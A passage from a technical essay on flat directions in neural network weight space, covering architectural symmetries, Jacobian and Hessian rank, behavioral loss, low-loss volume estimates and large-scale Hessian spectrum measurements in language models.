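Attention layers can have a similar redundancy. Each attention head has a pattern that sets how much weight every token gives to the others. If two heads have the same pattern on all the data, we can add parts of one head's value matrix to the other's and adjust their output matrices to keep the network's outputs the same. For heads of dimension d, this adds 2d² weight directions that don't change the outputs, or 8,192 when d is 64.

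Bushnaq and colleagues don't expect exact synchronization to be common in real models. They treat two units as approximately synchronized if their activations differ meaningfully on only a few inputs. Mixing the weights of such units raises the loss in proportion to the mismatch.

### Symmetries built into the architecture

Some weight changes leave a network's function the same on every possible input. Rescaling gives one such direction for each ReLU unit. Attention heads have many more, because one can multiply a head's value matrix by any invertible matrix and its output matrix by the inverse. In the standard form of attention, the same is true of the query and key matrices, which determine the head's attention pattern. Zhao and colleagues list these symmetries and several others. The following counts assume that the matrices have full rank.

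| Part of the network | Weight change that leaves the function the same | Flat directions |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU unit | Scale incoming weights up and outgoing weights down | 1 per unit |
| Two linear layers with h units between them | Mix the units and undo the mixing in the next layer | h² |
| Query and key matrices of a head of dimension d | Multiply one and compensate in the other | d² |
| Value and output matrices of a head of dimension d | Multiply one and compensate in the other | d² |
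| Unit followed by batch normalization, which standardizes its signal | Scale incoming weights | 1 per unit |
| Final matrix before softmax, which turns scores into probabilities | Add the same vector to every row | Number of columns |
| Trainable low-rank update UV with r columns in U | Multiply U and compensate in V | r² |

These directions are a small share of the total. In a model whose hidden vectors have 768 entries, a head of dimension 64 has four matrices of 49,152 weights each, or 196,608 weights in all. The two symmetries give 8,192 flat directions, or about 4%.

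Some symmetries give no flat direction. Swapping two hidden units along with their weights leaves the function the same, but the weights jump to a separate point in weight space. Flipping the signs of the weights into and out of a tanh unit has the same effect, because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x). Zhao and colleagues report that, under known conditions, tanh networks have no symmetries other than swaps and sign flips. Any flat directions in these networks must then come from the data or from special weights, rather than from the architecture.

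### Counting paths through a ReLU network

Neyshabur (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, asked whether rescaling accounts for all the flat directions of a ReLU network when we consider every possible input. His answer uses paths that run from an input to an output through one unit per layer. A path contributes the input value times the product of the weights along it if all its ReLU units are on, and zero otherwise. The output is the sum of the contributions from all paths.

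This separates the effect of the weights from the effect of the input. Let P(θ) be the matrix of derivatives of the path products with respect to the weights, with one row per path. Let a(x) list the input value at the start of each path, with a zero for every path that is off. For a network with one output, the gradient, and hence the feature map, is

φ(x) = P(θ)ᵀa(x).

The rank of J over all possible inputs is therefore at most the rank of P. Neyshabur proves that the two are equal if the vectors a(x) span as many dimensions as there are paths. He also proves that the rank of P equals the number of weights minus the number of hidden units, except on a set of weights with zero volume.

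His example has two inputs, two hidden layers of two units each, and one output. It has 10 weights, 8 paths and 4 internal nodes, so P has rank 6. To see why the eight paths aren't independent, note that the relative change in a path's product is, to first order, the sum of the relative changes in its weights. Suppose two connections, A and B, lead into the same unit and two routes, c and d, lead out of it. The relative changes along the four paths then satisfy

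Ac + Bd = Ad + Bc,

so any three determine the fourth. Counting back from the output, with two independent paths added at each layer, leaves 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. The four flat directions that remain are the four rescalings, one per hidden unit.

The condition on a(x) affects the rank of J even in this small network. If all four weights between the hidden layers are positive, both units in the second hidden layer fire whenever either unit in the first does, so they are synchronized. The block of two then has four free directions instead of two. The two rescalings of the first hidden layer bring the total to six flat directions, and the rank of J drops from 6 to 4.

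Units that output zero on every input also reduce the rank, because their outgoing weights have no effect. This happens when a unit receives only non-negative activations and its incoming weights and bias are all negative. Neyshabur conjectures that the chance of such configurations during training falls exponentially as networks grow. He also conjectures that weights satisfying the condition on a(x) exist and become more common in larger networks.

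For the digit classifier, the theorem puts the rank at about 267,000 weights minus 400, the number of hidden units. If the theorem's condition holds, rescaling alone leaves more than 99.8% of the weight directions able to change the output on some possible input. If the rank is much lower on plentiful data, the cause must be a narrow range of inputs or what the network has learned.

Grigsby and colleagues' functional dimension also depends on where the inputs fall. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* works through a network with one input, two hidden units and one output:

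f(x; θ) = ReLU(ReLU(2x − 5) + ReLU(4 − x) + 1).

The network has seven weights and biases, and its functional dimension is 5, the maximum for this architecture. Its output is 5 − x below 2.5, x between 2.5 and 4, and 2x − 4 above 4. If all the inputs in the sample are above 4, the rank of J is at most 2, because the gradients there change linearly with x. If the sample has inputs both below 2.5 and above 4, but none in between, the rank is at most 4. The rank can reach 5 only if the sample includes inputs from all three pieces.

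Two sets of weights that compute the same function can have different functional dimensions. Some ReLU networks have hidden symmetries, which are changes to the weights that preserve the function but aren't combinations of rescalings and swaps. For example, a single unit ReLU(ax + b) outputs zero for every x when (a, b) is (0, 0) or (0, −1), but no rescaling turns one into the other. Zhao and colleagues report that two-layer ReLU networks have no hidden symmetries unless two units switch at the same boundary. In experiments by Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, hidden symmetries were rarer in wider networks and more common in deeper ones.

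### Low rank and discarded information

Hebbar proposed in 2022 that gradients usually become linearly dependent because a network discards information that distinguishes its inputs. Suppose m inputs produce identical activations at some layer. From there on, the network performs the same calculation for all of them, so their outputs have the same gradient with respect to every later weight. The gradients can differ only in the earlier weights. With q earlier weights, the m gradients span at most q + 1 dimensions, so they must be linearly dependent once m exceeds q + 1.

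Discarding information early keeps q small, but the condition is still hard to meet. In the digit classifier, 235,500 weights and biases come before the activations of the first hidden layer. This count guarantees dependence only if more than 235,501 inputs have identical activations there, and MNIST has only 60,000 training images.

ReLU units can cause dependence much sooner. If every unit in a layer is off for all m inputs, and no connection bypasses the layer, the gradients with respect to the earlier weights are zero. The gradients with respect to the later weights are the same for all m inputs, so the m outputs together add at most 1 to the rank.

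A network can also lose information about its inputs without lowering the Jacobian's rank. Suppose f = a(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), with all three weights equal to 1. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both produce a hidden activation of 1, so the rest of the network receives the same value for each. But the gradients of f with respect to (w₁, w₂, a) at these inputs are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), which are linearly independent, so the Jacobian for the two inputs has rank 2.

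Readers of the post questioned its interpretation of low rank. One asked how five training examples that add no new constraint could amount to lost information, since they seemed redundant. Rohin Shah agreed that "information loss" was a questionable description. Spencer Becker-Kahn, commenting on Hebbar's post, accepted that discarding information in early layers can lower the rank, but doubted that a low rank must indicate lost information. He also warned that the claim could become circular, because if losing information means that a function is constant along some directions, then a low-rank Jacobian is almost part of the definition.

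Hebbar replied that low rank strongly suggests information loss but doesn't prove it, and asked for another plausible mechanism. A linear network f(x) = a·Wx provides one. Suppose W is an invertible 100 × 100 matrix and the network receives 200 different inputs. Because W is invertible, the hidden activations still distinguish all 200. But the gradient of f is linear in x, so the gradients span at most 100 dimensions and at least half of the 200 constraints are redundant. The rank is low because the function is simple compared with the number of inputs, even though the hidden layer loses no information.

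In a comment on the post, Lucius Bushnaq expected a looser relation to hold, guessing that the less information a network has for distinguishing data points, the broader the main directions of the loss's Hessian tend to be. Hebbar later stopped believing that the exact claim was relevant to practical networks. He thought an approximate version might hold, with something like a low determinant in place of low rank, but doubted that even this was of much value. The determinant of JJᵀ, for example, is the product of its eigenvalues and becomes small as the gradients approach linear dependence.

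### Activations and gradients in transformers

Estimating r·s requires measuring both the activations and the backward gradients. *DiaBlo*, a method that fine-tunes only the diagonal blocks of weight matrices, relies on both being low-rank. To check this, *DiaBlo* (2025) examined one randomly selected layer block of Llama3-8B, a language model, fine-tuned on math word problems. It defined a matrix's effective rank as the number of singular values needed to reach 95% of the sum of their squares. All the activation matrices and backward gradients in the block had low effective rank. The test covered only one block of one model, and the remaining 5% can still affect the outputs.

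Most directions can be flat even if the activations and gradients aren't extremely low-dimensional. In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, if the activations and gradients each spanned 1,000 dimensions (r = s = 1,000), or about a quarter of their space, at most 6% of the directions would be active.

Studies of activations alone mostly find low rank too. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) uses the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. The stable rank of the query, key and value activations was low in every layer of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and slightly lower for queries and keys than for values. *The Geometry of Semantic Space* (2026) reports that the stable rank of the covariance of key vectors on ordinary text ranged from 16 to 26 in Qwen3 and Gemma models and leveled off near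 50 in LLaMA. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) also describes low-rank structure in attention activations, using an entropy-based effective rank like the one Lok applied to J.

Low-dimensional activations can make very different matrices nearly interchangeable. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) shows this with translators, which are matrices trained to convert a model's intermediate activations into next-token predictions. In GPT-2 Small, the best rank-64 approximation to the difference between a full-rank translator and the identity matrix kept only 59% of that difference's squared size. Truncating the translator this way raised the error in its predicted probabilities by 54%, but the error of a translator trained at rank 64 from the start was within 7% of the full-rank one's. The two trained translators need to agree only on activations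 that the model produces, and only in the parts of their outputs that affect the final readout. These are the same two kinds of freedom as in gᵀDh = 0, although the translators are separate from the model's own weights.

Unusually large activations can make a layer appear lower-dimensional than it is. In *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), one or two components explained 50–90% of the variance in the middle layers of models with very large activations, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B, where some reached about 8,000. Llama-3-8B and OLMo-1124-7B, whose activations grew more gradually and peaked at 30–40, needed hundreds of components at every depth.

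Stable rank is especially sensitive to such outliers. If the mean squared activation is 10,000 along one direction and 1 along each of 999 others, the stable rank is only 1.1. But changing the weights applied to the other 999 directions still moves the next layer's signals as much as it would without the outlier.

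## From unchanged outputs to a flat loss

The loss depends on the weights only through the outputs, so a weight change that leaves every output the same also leaves the loss the same. Small changes in the outputs have a bounded effect on the loss. Under squared error, the network's root-mean-square error can change by at most the root-mean-square change in its outputs. For example, if the error is 0.1 and a weight change moves the outputs by 0.01, the new error lies between 0.09 and 0.11. Classifiers and language models usually train on cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. Moving the scores for one input by a distance d changes the loss on that input by at most √2 · d.

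Stable outputs therefore imply a stable loss. *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* (2022) makes the stronger claim that at a local minimum, the Hessian of the loss has the same rank as J, so the loss and the outputs have the same number of flat directions. The ranks are equal only under certain conditions.

### The two terms of the Hessian

Write the loss as L(θ) = ℓ(F(θ)), where ℓ turns the stacked outputs into one number. The chain rule gives the gradient Jᵀ∇ℓ, where ∇ℓ lists how fast the loss changes with each output. Both J and ∇ℓ depend on the weights, so differentiating again gives two terms:

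H = JᵀAJ + Σᵢ (∂ℓ/∂Fᵢ) ∇²Fᵢ.

A is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs, and ∇²Fᵢ is the matrix of second derivatives of output i with respect to the weights.

JᵀAJ is the Gauss-Newton term. It is the Hessian the loss would have if the outputs followed the linear approximation F(θ) + Jδ exactly. *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs* (2025) describes this term as capturing the curvature of the loss function and dropping that of the model. The sum on the right is the network-curvature term, which Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024) call the nonlinear modeling error in *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*.

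For the squared error ½‖F − y‖² with targets y, the slope ∇ℓ is the list of errors F − y, and A is the identity matrix. If the network fits every training output exactly, the errors are zero, so the network-curvature term vanishes and H = JᵀJ. Since δᵀJᵀJδ = ‖Jδ‖², the loss has zero curvature along δ exactly when Jδ = 0. H therefore has the same rank as J, and its eigenvalues are the squared singular values of J.

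An exact fit is a stronger condition than a minimum. In the comments on the post, Spencer Becker-Kahn pointed out that behavior can change while the loss stays constant, and asked for a more detailed explanation of how the two are linked. Hebbar replied that a minimum requires only Jᵀ∇ℓ = 0, so errors can remain as long as no small weight change reduces the loss to first order. He concluded that the ranks must agree at a minimum of a regression task where the network fits the data perfectly.

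### When errors remain

Three networks with a single weight show what can happen. Each is at a global minimum of the squared error.

| Outputs | Targets | Weight | Gauss-Newton term | Network-curvature term | Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ | 1 | θ = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| θ² | −1 | θ = 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| cos θ and sin θ | 0 and 0 | any θ | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The network with output θ fits its target, so the ranks agree. The output θ² doesn't change to first order at θ = 0, but the loss still curves upward there. The network with outputs cos θ and sin θ has the opposite mismatch, since its outputs change with the weight but its loss is ½ everywhere.

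*Stochastic and Noisy Oracles in Smooth Continuous Optimization* (2026) bounds the network-curvature term under squared error. If every output's second-derivative matrix has norm at most B, the term has norm at most B times the sum of the absolute errors. The cosine and sine network reaches this bound at θ = 0, where B is 1 and the errors are 1 and 0. The bound shrinks as the fit improves, but the term is not necessarily small at a minimum. *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* (2026) makes the same point about stationary points, where the gradient of the loss is zero.

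Away from a minimum, the term can have either sign. In the network w₂w₁x from earlier, with both weights and the input equal to 1, the direction (1, −1) is first-order flat. A step of t along it changes the output from 1 to 1 − t². If the target is 2, the loss is ½(1 + t²)², which rises with t. If the target is 0, the loss is ½(1 − t²)², which falls at first.

A small network-curvature term can leave the Hessian's large eigenvalues nearly unchanged and still alter the number of flat directions. *A New Perspective on Shampoo's Preconditioner* (2024) cites earlier work in which the Gauss-Newton term closely tracked the full Hessian during training. But the Gauss-Newton term is exactly zero along J's flat directions, so any curvature of the loss there comes from the network-curvature term. *Unraveling the Hessian* (2024) attributes the many eigenvalues near zero to the network-curvature term.

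Dauphin and colleagues found that the term can affect training. They trained image classifiers with a penalty on the length of the loss gradient, which brings the Hessian into each training step. Some networks used ReLU units, whose second derivative is zero except at the switching point. Others used GELU, a smooth alternative whose second derivative is generally nonzero. On ImageNet, a large image dataset, both kinds of network reached 76.8% accuracy without the penalty. As the penalty strength increased to 0.1, accuracy rose with GELU and fell with ReLU.

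To test whether the second derivative was responsible, Dauphin and colleagues changed only how the training software computed it. They gave ReLU an artificial second derivative and set GELU's to zero, and the effect of the penalty changed accordingly. This is evidence about the course of training, and they accept that the term can become small late in training, when the errors are small.

### Confident predictions

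Cross-entropy causes a different problem, because its curvature in the outputs is not constant. Let the outputs be raw scores and let p be the list of probabilities that softmax computes from them for one input. The part of A for that input is

diag(p) − ppᵀ,

where diag(p) is the matrix with p on its diagonal. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so this matrix has one zero eigenvalue. The others are positive for finite scores. The Gauss-Newton term can therefore lose at most one unit of rank per input compared with J.

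The sizes of the eigenvalues change much more than the rank. The trace of this matrix is the sum of p(1 − p) over the possible answers. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) shows that the trace is (C − 1)/C when the network spreads probability evenly over C answers, and that it falls as predictions become confident. With ten answers, the trace is 0.9 when the probabilities are equal and about 0.02 when one answer has 99% and the rest share the remainder equally.

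With only two answers, the loss depends on the margin, the gap between the score of the correct answer and that of its rival.

| Margin | Probability of correct answer | Loss | Curvature in the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0067 | 0.0066 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 0.000045 |

Suppose the margin equals a single weight. Then J is 1 in every row, and changing the weight by 1 always changes the margin by 1. But the curvature of the loss is about 5,500 times smaller at a margin of 10 than at 0.

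Training tends to move networks toward this flat region. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, training can keep lowering the loss by scaling up the network's scores, and no finite weights bring the loss to zero. *Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) argues that the Hessian should shrink as this happens, because larger weights can increase the derivatives of the scores only polynomially, while the curvature of the loss with respect to the scores falls exponentially.

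Each bias in the final layer adds directly to one score, so J for these biases is an identity matrix on every input. *Flatland* (2026) uses these biases to bound the Hessian's largest eigenvalue from below. If the squared error is averaged over K outputs, its second derivative with respect to each bias is 2/K however well the network fits, whereas cross-entropy has no such lower bound.

A flat loss can therefore come from confident predictions, even if the outputs change when the weights do. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) shows that, for two-layer ReLU networks with one input, arbitrarily flat solutions can fit the training data under logistic loss, which is cross-entropy with two answers. It adds that gradient descent with large steps can reach the same sharpness by making the function either smoother or more confident.

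Higher confidence does not necessarily make a classifier's answers more robust either. Doubling the weights and biases of a linear final layer doubles every margin, but it also doubles the score changes caused by noise in earlier layers. The same noise therefore flips exactly the same answers as before, even though the loss has much lower curvature at confident predictions.

The relative flatness measures described earlier can have the same weakness. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) examines one that multiplies the squared size of the final weights by a curvature factor, 1 − ‖p‖². This factor equals the sum of p(1 − p), so the measure can change substantially with confidence even when the classifier's answers stay the same.

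Hebbar proposed treating the probabilities as the outputs, because the loss's matrix of second derivatives is then diagonal. But a diagonal matrix preserves the rank only if none of its diagonal entries are zero. With one correct answer per input, the loss depends only on that answer's probability, so the entries for the other answers are zero. The parameter Jacobian of the probabilities also shrinks as predictions become confident, because large changes in the scores then barely change the probabilities.

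### Behavioral loss

The loss can also stay flat while the outputs change a lot, if one set of errors replaces another with the same loss. Under squared error, all the output vectors with the same loss lie on a sphere around the targets. For the cosine and sine network above, the outputs move around a circle of radius 1. The sphere shrinks to a point only when the fit is exact, so only then must all networks with the same loss give the same outputs.

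Behavioral loss avoids this by replacing the targets with the original network's own outputs. For original weights θ* and n chosen inputs, Bushnaq and colleagues define it as

L_B(θ) = (1/n) Σₓ ‖f(x; θ) − f(x; θ*)‖².

At θ* every difference is zero, so the network-curvature term is zero too, even if training stopped early or the network fits its data badly. The Hessian of the behavioral loss at θ* is therefore (2/n)JᵀJ, which has the same rank as J. Matveev and colleagues include a factor of ½ in their definition of the loss, which cancels the 2. They also show that for squared error on the training inputs, their behavioral Hessian equals the Gauss-Newton term of the ordinary loss.

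For a small weight change δ, the behavioral loss is about ‖Jδ‖²/n. Under isotropic noise it therefore averages σ² tr(JJᵀ)/n, by the earlier formula.

Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, may suit language models better. With KL divergence, the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ appears again between Jᵀ and J. KL divergence ignores score changes that don't change the probabilities, and it gives little weight to small score changes where predictions are confident. Matveev and colleagues compare the raw scores of their digit classifiers, so both kinds of change count in full. The better choice depends on whether the user needs stable scores or stable probabilities.

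The drawback of this repair is that behavioral loss measures how much outputs change, regardless of whether they improve. Suppose an output is 0.9 and its target is 1. Moving the output to 1 or to 0.8 adds the same squared change, 0.01, to the behavioral loss. But the squared error falls from 0.01 to zero in the first case and rises to 0.04 in the second. Bushnaq and colleagues mention a transformer trained on modular addition whose loss improves when researchers disable certain parts. Its behavioral loss would rise despite that improvement. An untrained network also has zero behavioral loss when compared with itself, however poor its outputs are.

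Averaging can also hide large changes. If the output changes by 10 on one input and stays the same on the other 9,999, the behavioral loss is only 0.01.

### The volume of a low-loss region

The Hessian also gives an estimate of how many nearby weight settings keep the loss low. Near a minimum, write λᵢ for the Hessian's eigenvalues and cᵢ for the distance moved along each of its principal directions. To second order, the loss rises by ½(λ₁c₁² + λ₂c₂² + …). If every eigenvalue is positive, the weights where it rises by less than ε fill an ellipsoid that reaches √(2ε/λᵢ) from its center in direction i. For N weights, its volume is

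V_N (2ε)^(N/2) / √(λ₁λ₂ … λ_N),

where V_N is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in N dimensions. A single zero eigenvalue makes the denominator zero and the estimate infinite.

Sometimes the region really is infinite. For the three-weight network on the inputs 0 and 2π, with half the summed squared change in its outputs as the loss, the eigenvalues are about 41.6, 1.9 and 0. At ε = 0.01, the region extends 0.022 and 0.10 along the active directions and infinitely far along the flat one. The network isn't robust despite this infinite volume, because noise of 0.1 on each weight raises the loss by 0.22 on average, 22 times the threshold.

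In other cases the infinity is only an artifact of the quadratic approximation. A commenter on *Why I stopped being into basin broadness* gave the example of a loss w²ᵏ in one weight. For every whole number k above 1, the second derivative at zero is zero, so the quadratic estimate is infinite. The true region is finite. For ε = 0.0001, it reaches 0.1 from the minimum when k is 2 and about 0.4 when k is 5. (The learning coefficient, from singular learning theory, distinguishes these cases.)

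The two fixes for infinite volume mentioned earlier also make the quadratic estimate finite. A weight penalty of ½γ‖θ‖² adds γ to every eigenvalue, so the region reaches √(2ε/γ) in a flat direction. The estimated volume then depends heavily on γ. Reducing γ by a factor of 100 makes the region ten times as long in each flat direction, so with 990 flat directions the volume grows by a factor of 10⁹⁹⁰. The penalty can also move the minimum away from an exact fit, which brings back the network-curvature term.

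The other repair counts each setting of the weights in proportion to its probability under a prior, such as the distribution used to initialize them. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) use a Gaussian or uniform distribution in this way to estimate the volume of a neighborhood of networks with similar behavior. An existing fast estimator often gives only a lower bound on this volume. They improve the bound by using gradient information to sample the directions that contribute most.

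A Gaussian prior with standard deviation s on every weight gives a simple formula if we also replace the sharp threshold with a gradual one, weighting each setting by e^(−rise/ε). Apart from a factor for the distance between the minimum and the center of the prior, direction i multiplies the volume by

1 / √(1 + s²λᵢ/ε).

A flat direction contributes a factor of 1, because the prior alone limits it. Steeper directions contribute smaller factors, so rank alone doesn't determine the volume. Lucius Bushnaq had made this objection in a comment on Hebbar's post, arguing that once there is a prior, it can matter a great deal whether a direction is extremely steep or half as wide as the prior.

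The three 1,000-weight networks from earlier show that one network can have a far smaller volume than another and still be as robust to noise. With s = 1, ε = 0.01 and a loss of half the summed squared output change, network A, with ten singular values of 1, has a volume of about 10⁻¹⁰. Network B, with ten singular values of 10, has a volume of about 10⁻²⁰. Network C, with a thousand singular values of 0.1, has a volume of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹, but it is as robust as A to isotropic noise and more robust to the worst change. C's volume is tiny because all thousand directions reduce it slightly.

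## How many directions matter, and on which inputs

The examples so far gave the singular values. For a real network, researchers have to estimate them, usually from a matrix too large for any computer to store, and then decide which are small enough to ignore. The number of directions that matter also depends on the inputs they choose.

### Measuring a matrix that is too large to store

For a small network, one can compute J row by row and find all its singular values directly, but this soon becomes impractical as the network grows. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) points out that the computation needed to find every eigenvalue of an N × N matrix grows as N³, while estimates based on random vectors need computation proportional only to N. For a model with 168 million weights, N³ is about 5 × 10²⁴. Using the neural tangent kernel instead doesn't solve the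 problem, because its size grows with the number of outputs. According to *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025), the full kernel of an ImageNet classifier would need more memory than most data centers have.

Large-scale methods therefore multiply the matrix by vectors without building it. One can estimate Jv by moving the weights a tiny distance along v and measuring how much the outputs change per unit of distance, or have the training software compute the derivative exactly. One can compute Jᵀu by running backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, on the sum of the outputs weighted by u. Using Jv as u then gives JᵀJv.

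The trace is the easiest quantity to estimate this way. The earlier formula for isotropic noise lets us estimate it by adding a little noise to the weights, averaging the squared output change and dividing by σ². Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Reach*, get the same number from the lengths of individual gradients. Their whole analysis less than doubles the compute and memory that training needs.

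The trace doesn't show how the total divides among directions. To find that out, researchers commonly use the Lanczos method on a symmetric matrix such as JᵀJ or the Hessian:

1. Start with a random vector of length 1 in weight space, called a probe.
2. Multiply it by the matrix, remove any part of the result that lies along earlier vectors, and rescale the rest to length 1. Repeat this m times.
3. Put the coefficients from these steps into a small m × m matrix and find its eigenvalues.

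Each of the m eigenvalues represents a group of eigenvalues of the large matrix. A random probe has, on average, the same squared component along every direction, so the share of its squared length that lies along a group's directions estimates the share of all directions in that group.

The number of steps limits how small an eigenvalue can be resolved. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) use the rule of thumb that m steps resolve eigenvalues down to about 1/m² of the largest. They ran 1,200 steps on a language model with 168 million weights, enough to resolve eigenvalues about 1.5 million times smaller than the largest. The vectors from one run took up about 750 gigabytes, spread over 16 graphics processors. A single random probe was enough because each small eigenvalue in the estimate already averages over a large block of directions.

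By the same rule, ten steps resolve eigenvalues only down to a hundredth of the largest, which seriously limits measurements of the biggest models. *HessFormer* (2025) examined a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model but couldn't go beyond ten steps, because the vectors stopped being perpendicular and false "ghost" eigenvalues appeared. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, also used ten steps for OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model, and call the plot "only indicative". Such runs can find very large positive or negative eigenvalues, but they can't count the flat directions. Resolving eigenvalues down to the cutoff that Lok and Matveev and colleagues apply, one millionth of the largest, would take about 1,000 steps.

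Granziol and Juarev approximate each Hessian product from the loss gradients at two nearby weight settings, and the distance between the settings affects the result. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, isolated large eigenvalues appeared with steps between 0.0001 and 0.001 from the original weights, but disappeared at 0.00001 and 0.01. If the step is too short, rounding errors are large relative to the difference between the gradients, and if it is too long, the method averages the curvature over a stretch of weight space.

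Many methods save computation by treating each layer separately, which ignores how changes in different layers combine. Granziol and Juarev tested this on Qwen-0.6B, a language model they divided into 28 blocks. They multiplied the Hessian by a random vector, with and without the terms that link different blocks. Leaving those terms out caused an average relative error of 0.94, so the error was almost as large as the correct result. For a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model fine-tuned on code, the error was 1.21. Adding up layer-by-layer counts of active directions may therefore describe the whole network poorly.

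### What the spectra look like

Meterez and colleagues recount that the first measurements came in 2016 and 2017, when Sagun and colleagues computed exact Hessian eigenvalues for small networks. From 2018, Papyan, Ghorbani and others applied the Lanczos method to image classifiers. The trained classifiers' eigenvalues tended to separate into a large bulk and a few outliers, about one per class. A classifier of ten digits would then have about ten steep directions, however many weights it has.

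Language models have a similar pattern with many more outliers. Meterez and colleagues measured the Gauss-Newton term, JᵀAJ, for cross-entropy over 10 million tokens. Their model chooses among 8,192 tokens. When they trained it on 1 or 64 sequences per step, the spectrum split near the 8,192nd eigenvalue, and the steeper directions lay mostly in the final matrix, which computes the scores. With 1,024 sequences per step, the split disappeared. Even 8,192 directions are only about 0.005% of the model's 168 million.

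Beyond the split, the eigenvalues fall smoothly rather than all dropping to near zero. They follow a power law, with the i-th largest roughly proportional to i^(−0.96). Their eigenvectors are spread over all the layers in proportion to each layer's number of weights. No gap separates used directions from unused ones, at least down to the smallest eigenvalues the method can resolve.

Each weak direction has little effect, but together they matter for random noise, because its average effect depends on the trace, the sum of the eigenvalues. By the power law, the directions ranked from 1 million to 10 million have eigenvalues about nine times smaller than those ranked from 100,000 to 1 million. But there are ten times as many of them, so they add about 10% more to the trace.

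Meterez and colleagues include the layers' learning-rate multipliers in their matrices, so steps of equal length in their coordinates aren't equal changes to every stored weight. The sum above therefore describes noise that is isotropic in those coordinates. They found that the power law's exponent stayed the same when they rescaled the weights the way the Adam training algorithm does, which suggests that the slow decline doesn't depend on one particular scaling.

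The tail eigenvalues of the full Hessian fall even more slowly, roughly as i^(−0.65). This difference must come from the network-curvature term, although the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian and the Gauss-Newton term match.

Kernel measurements on image classifiers also suggest that few weight directions matter. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* trained three convolutional networks, with 4.8 to 11.1 million weights, on 1,000 images from ten categories until they classified every image correctly. Each network had at most 10,000 outputs across those images, so more than 99.7% of its weight directions had to be flat on them, whatever it learned. The density of the kernel's eigenvalues λ near zero fitted a curve proportional to λ^(−α)e^(−β/λ), with positive α and β. This curve drops to zero as λ approaches zero, so it describes many small eigenvalues but almost none that vanish.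 *Efficient Analysis of the Distilled Neural Tangent Kernel* (2026) found that the kernel for a single class has an effective rank far below the number of images.

Small eigenvalues can also matter for learning. Nikolaou and colleagues measured which eigenvalues of the kernel drive the fall in the loss at each point in training. They divide each eigenvalue by the trace and average the results, weighting each by the share of the loss's gradient with respect to the outputs that lies along its eigenvector. The average is near 1 if one dominant direction drives learning, and near 0 if directions with small eigenvalues do. In Llama 2-type language models trained on short stories, the average fell during training, and fell further in larger models. Nikolaou and colleagues suggest that larger models reach lower losses because they can keep learning from these weak directions.

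### How the cutoff changes the count

With a power-law spectrum, the number of directions that matter depends almost entirely on the eigenvalue cutoff, so a reported count of active directions means little without it. If the i-th eigenvalue is proportional to i^(−0.96), lowering the cutoff by a factor of 10 multiplies the count by about 11. With the Hessian's exponent of 0.65, the same change multiplies it by about 35.

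Measures of effective rank that have no explicit cutoff also depend on a choice of formula. *The Spectral Dimension of NTKs is Constant* (2025) proposes dividing the squared sum of the kernel's eigenvalues by the sum of their squares, and illustrates this with the eigenvalues 10, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The paper reports about 1.05, but its formula gives 225/105, or about 2.1. Other common formulas give very different answers for the same eigenvalues.

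| Rule | Effective rank |
|---|---|
| Count eigenvalues above one millionth of the largest | 6 |
| Count the eigenvalues needed to reach 95% of the sum | 6 |
| Exponentiate the entropy of the singular values | 5.2 |
| Exponentiate the entropy of the eigenvalues | 3.2 |
| Divide the squared sum of the eigenvalues by the sum of their squares | 2.1 |
| Divide the sum of the eigenvalues by the largest | 1.5 |

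The two entropy rules apply the same formula, one to singular values and the other to eigenvalues. The eigenvalues are the squares of the singular values, and squaring makes the largest stand out more, which lowers the result. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* (2026) uses both versions, applying the formula to the singular values of weight and gradient matrices and to the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix for the network's activations.

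None of these rules changes how the network responds to noise. The trace is 15 in every row of the table, so isotropic noise has an average squared effect of 15σ². Five of the six directions are weak compared with the first, but together they account for a third of that effect.

*Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) scales all gradients to the same length before computing the kernel's effective rank. Its example is two inputs whose gradients are perpendicular but have different lengths, so that the kernel's eigenvalues are 1/3 and 2/3. Without the scaling, the effective rank is below 2 even though the network can learn the two outputs independently. Scaling makes sense for counting the directions in which learning takes place, but it discards the lengths, which matter for noise.

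The effective rank can also stay low however much data one adds. *The Spectral Dimension of NTKs is Constant* shows that the expected value of its measure of effective rank levels off as the number of inputs n grows. For a network with one output, the trace is the sum of n squared gradient lengths, one per input, so it grows in proportion to n and its square grows as n². The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of the squares of all n² kernel entries, so it also grows as n², and the ratio of the two settles at a constant. Meanwhile, the ordinary rank may keep rising, up to the number of weights. So a network can have a low effective rank on a large dataset and still have no flat directions.

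### Digits and random noise

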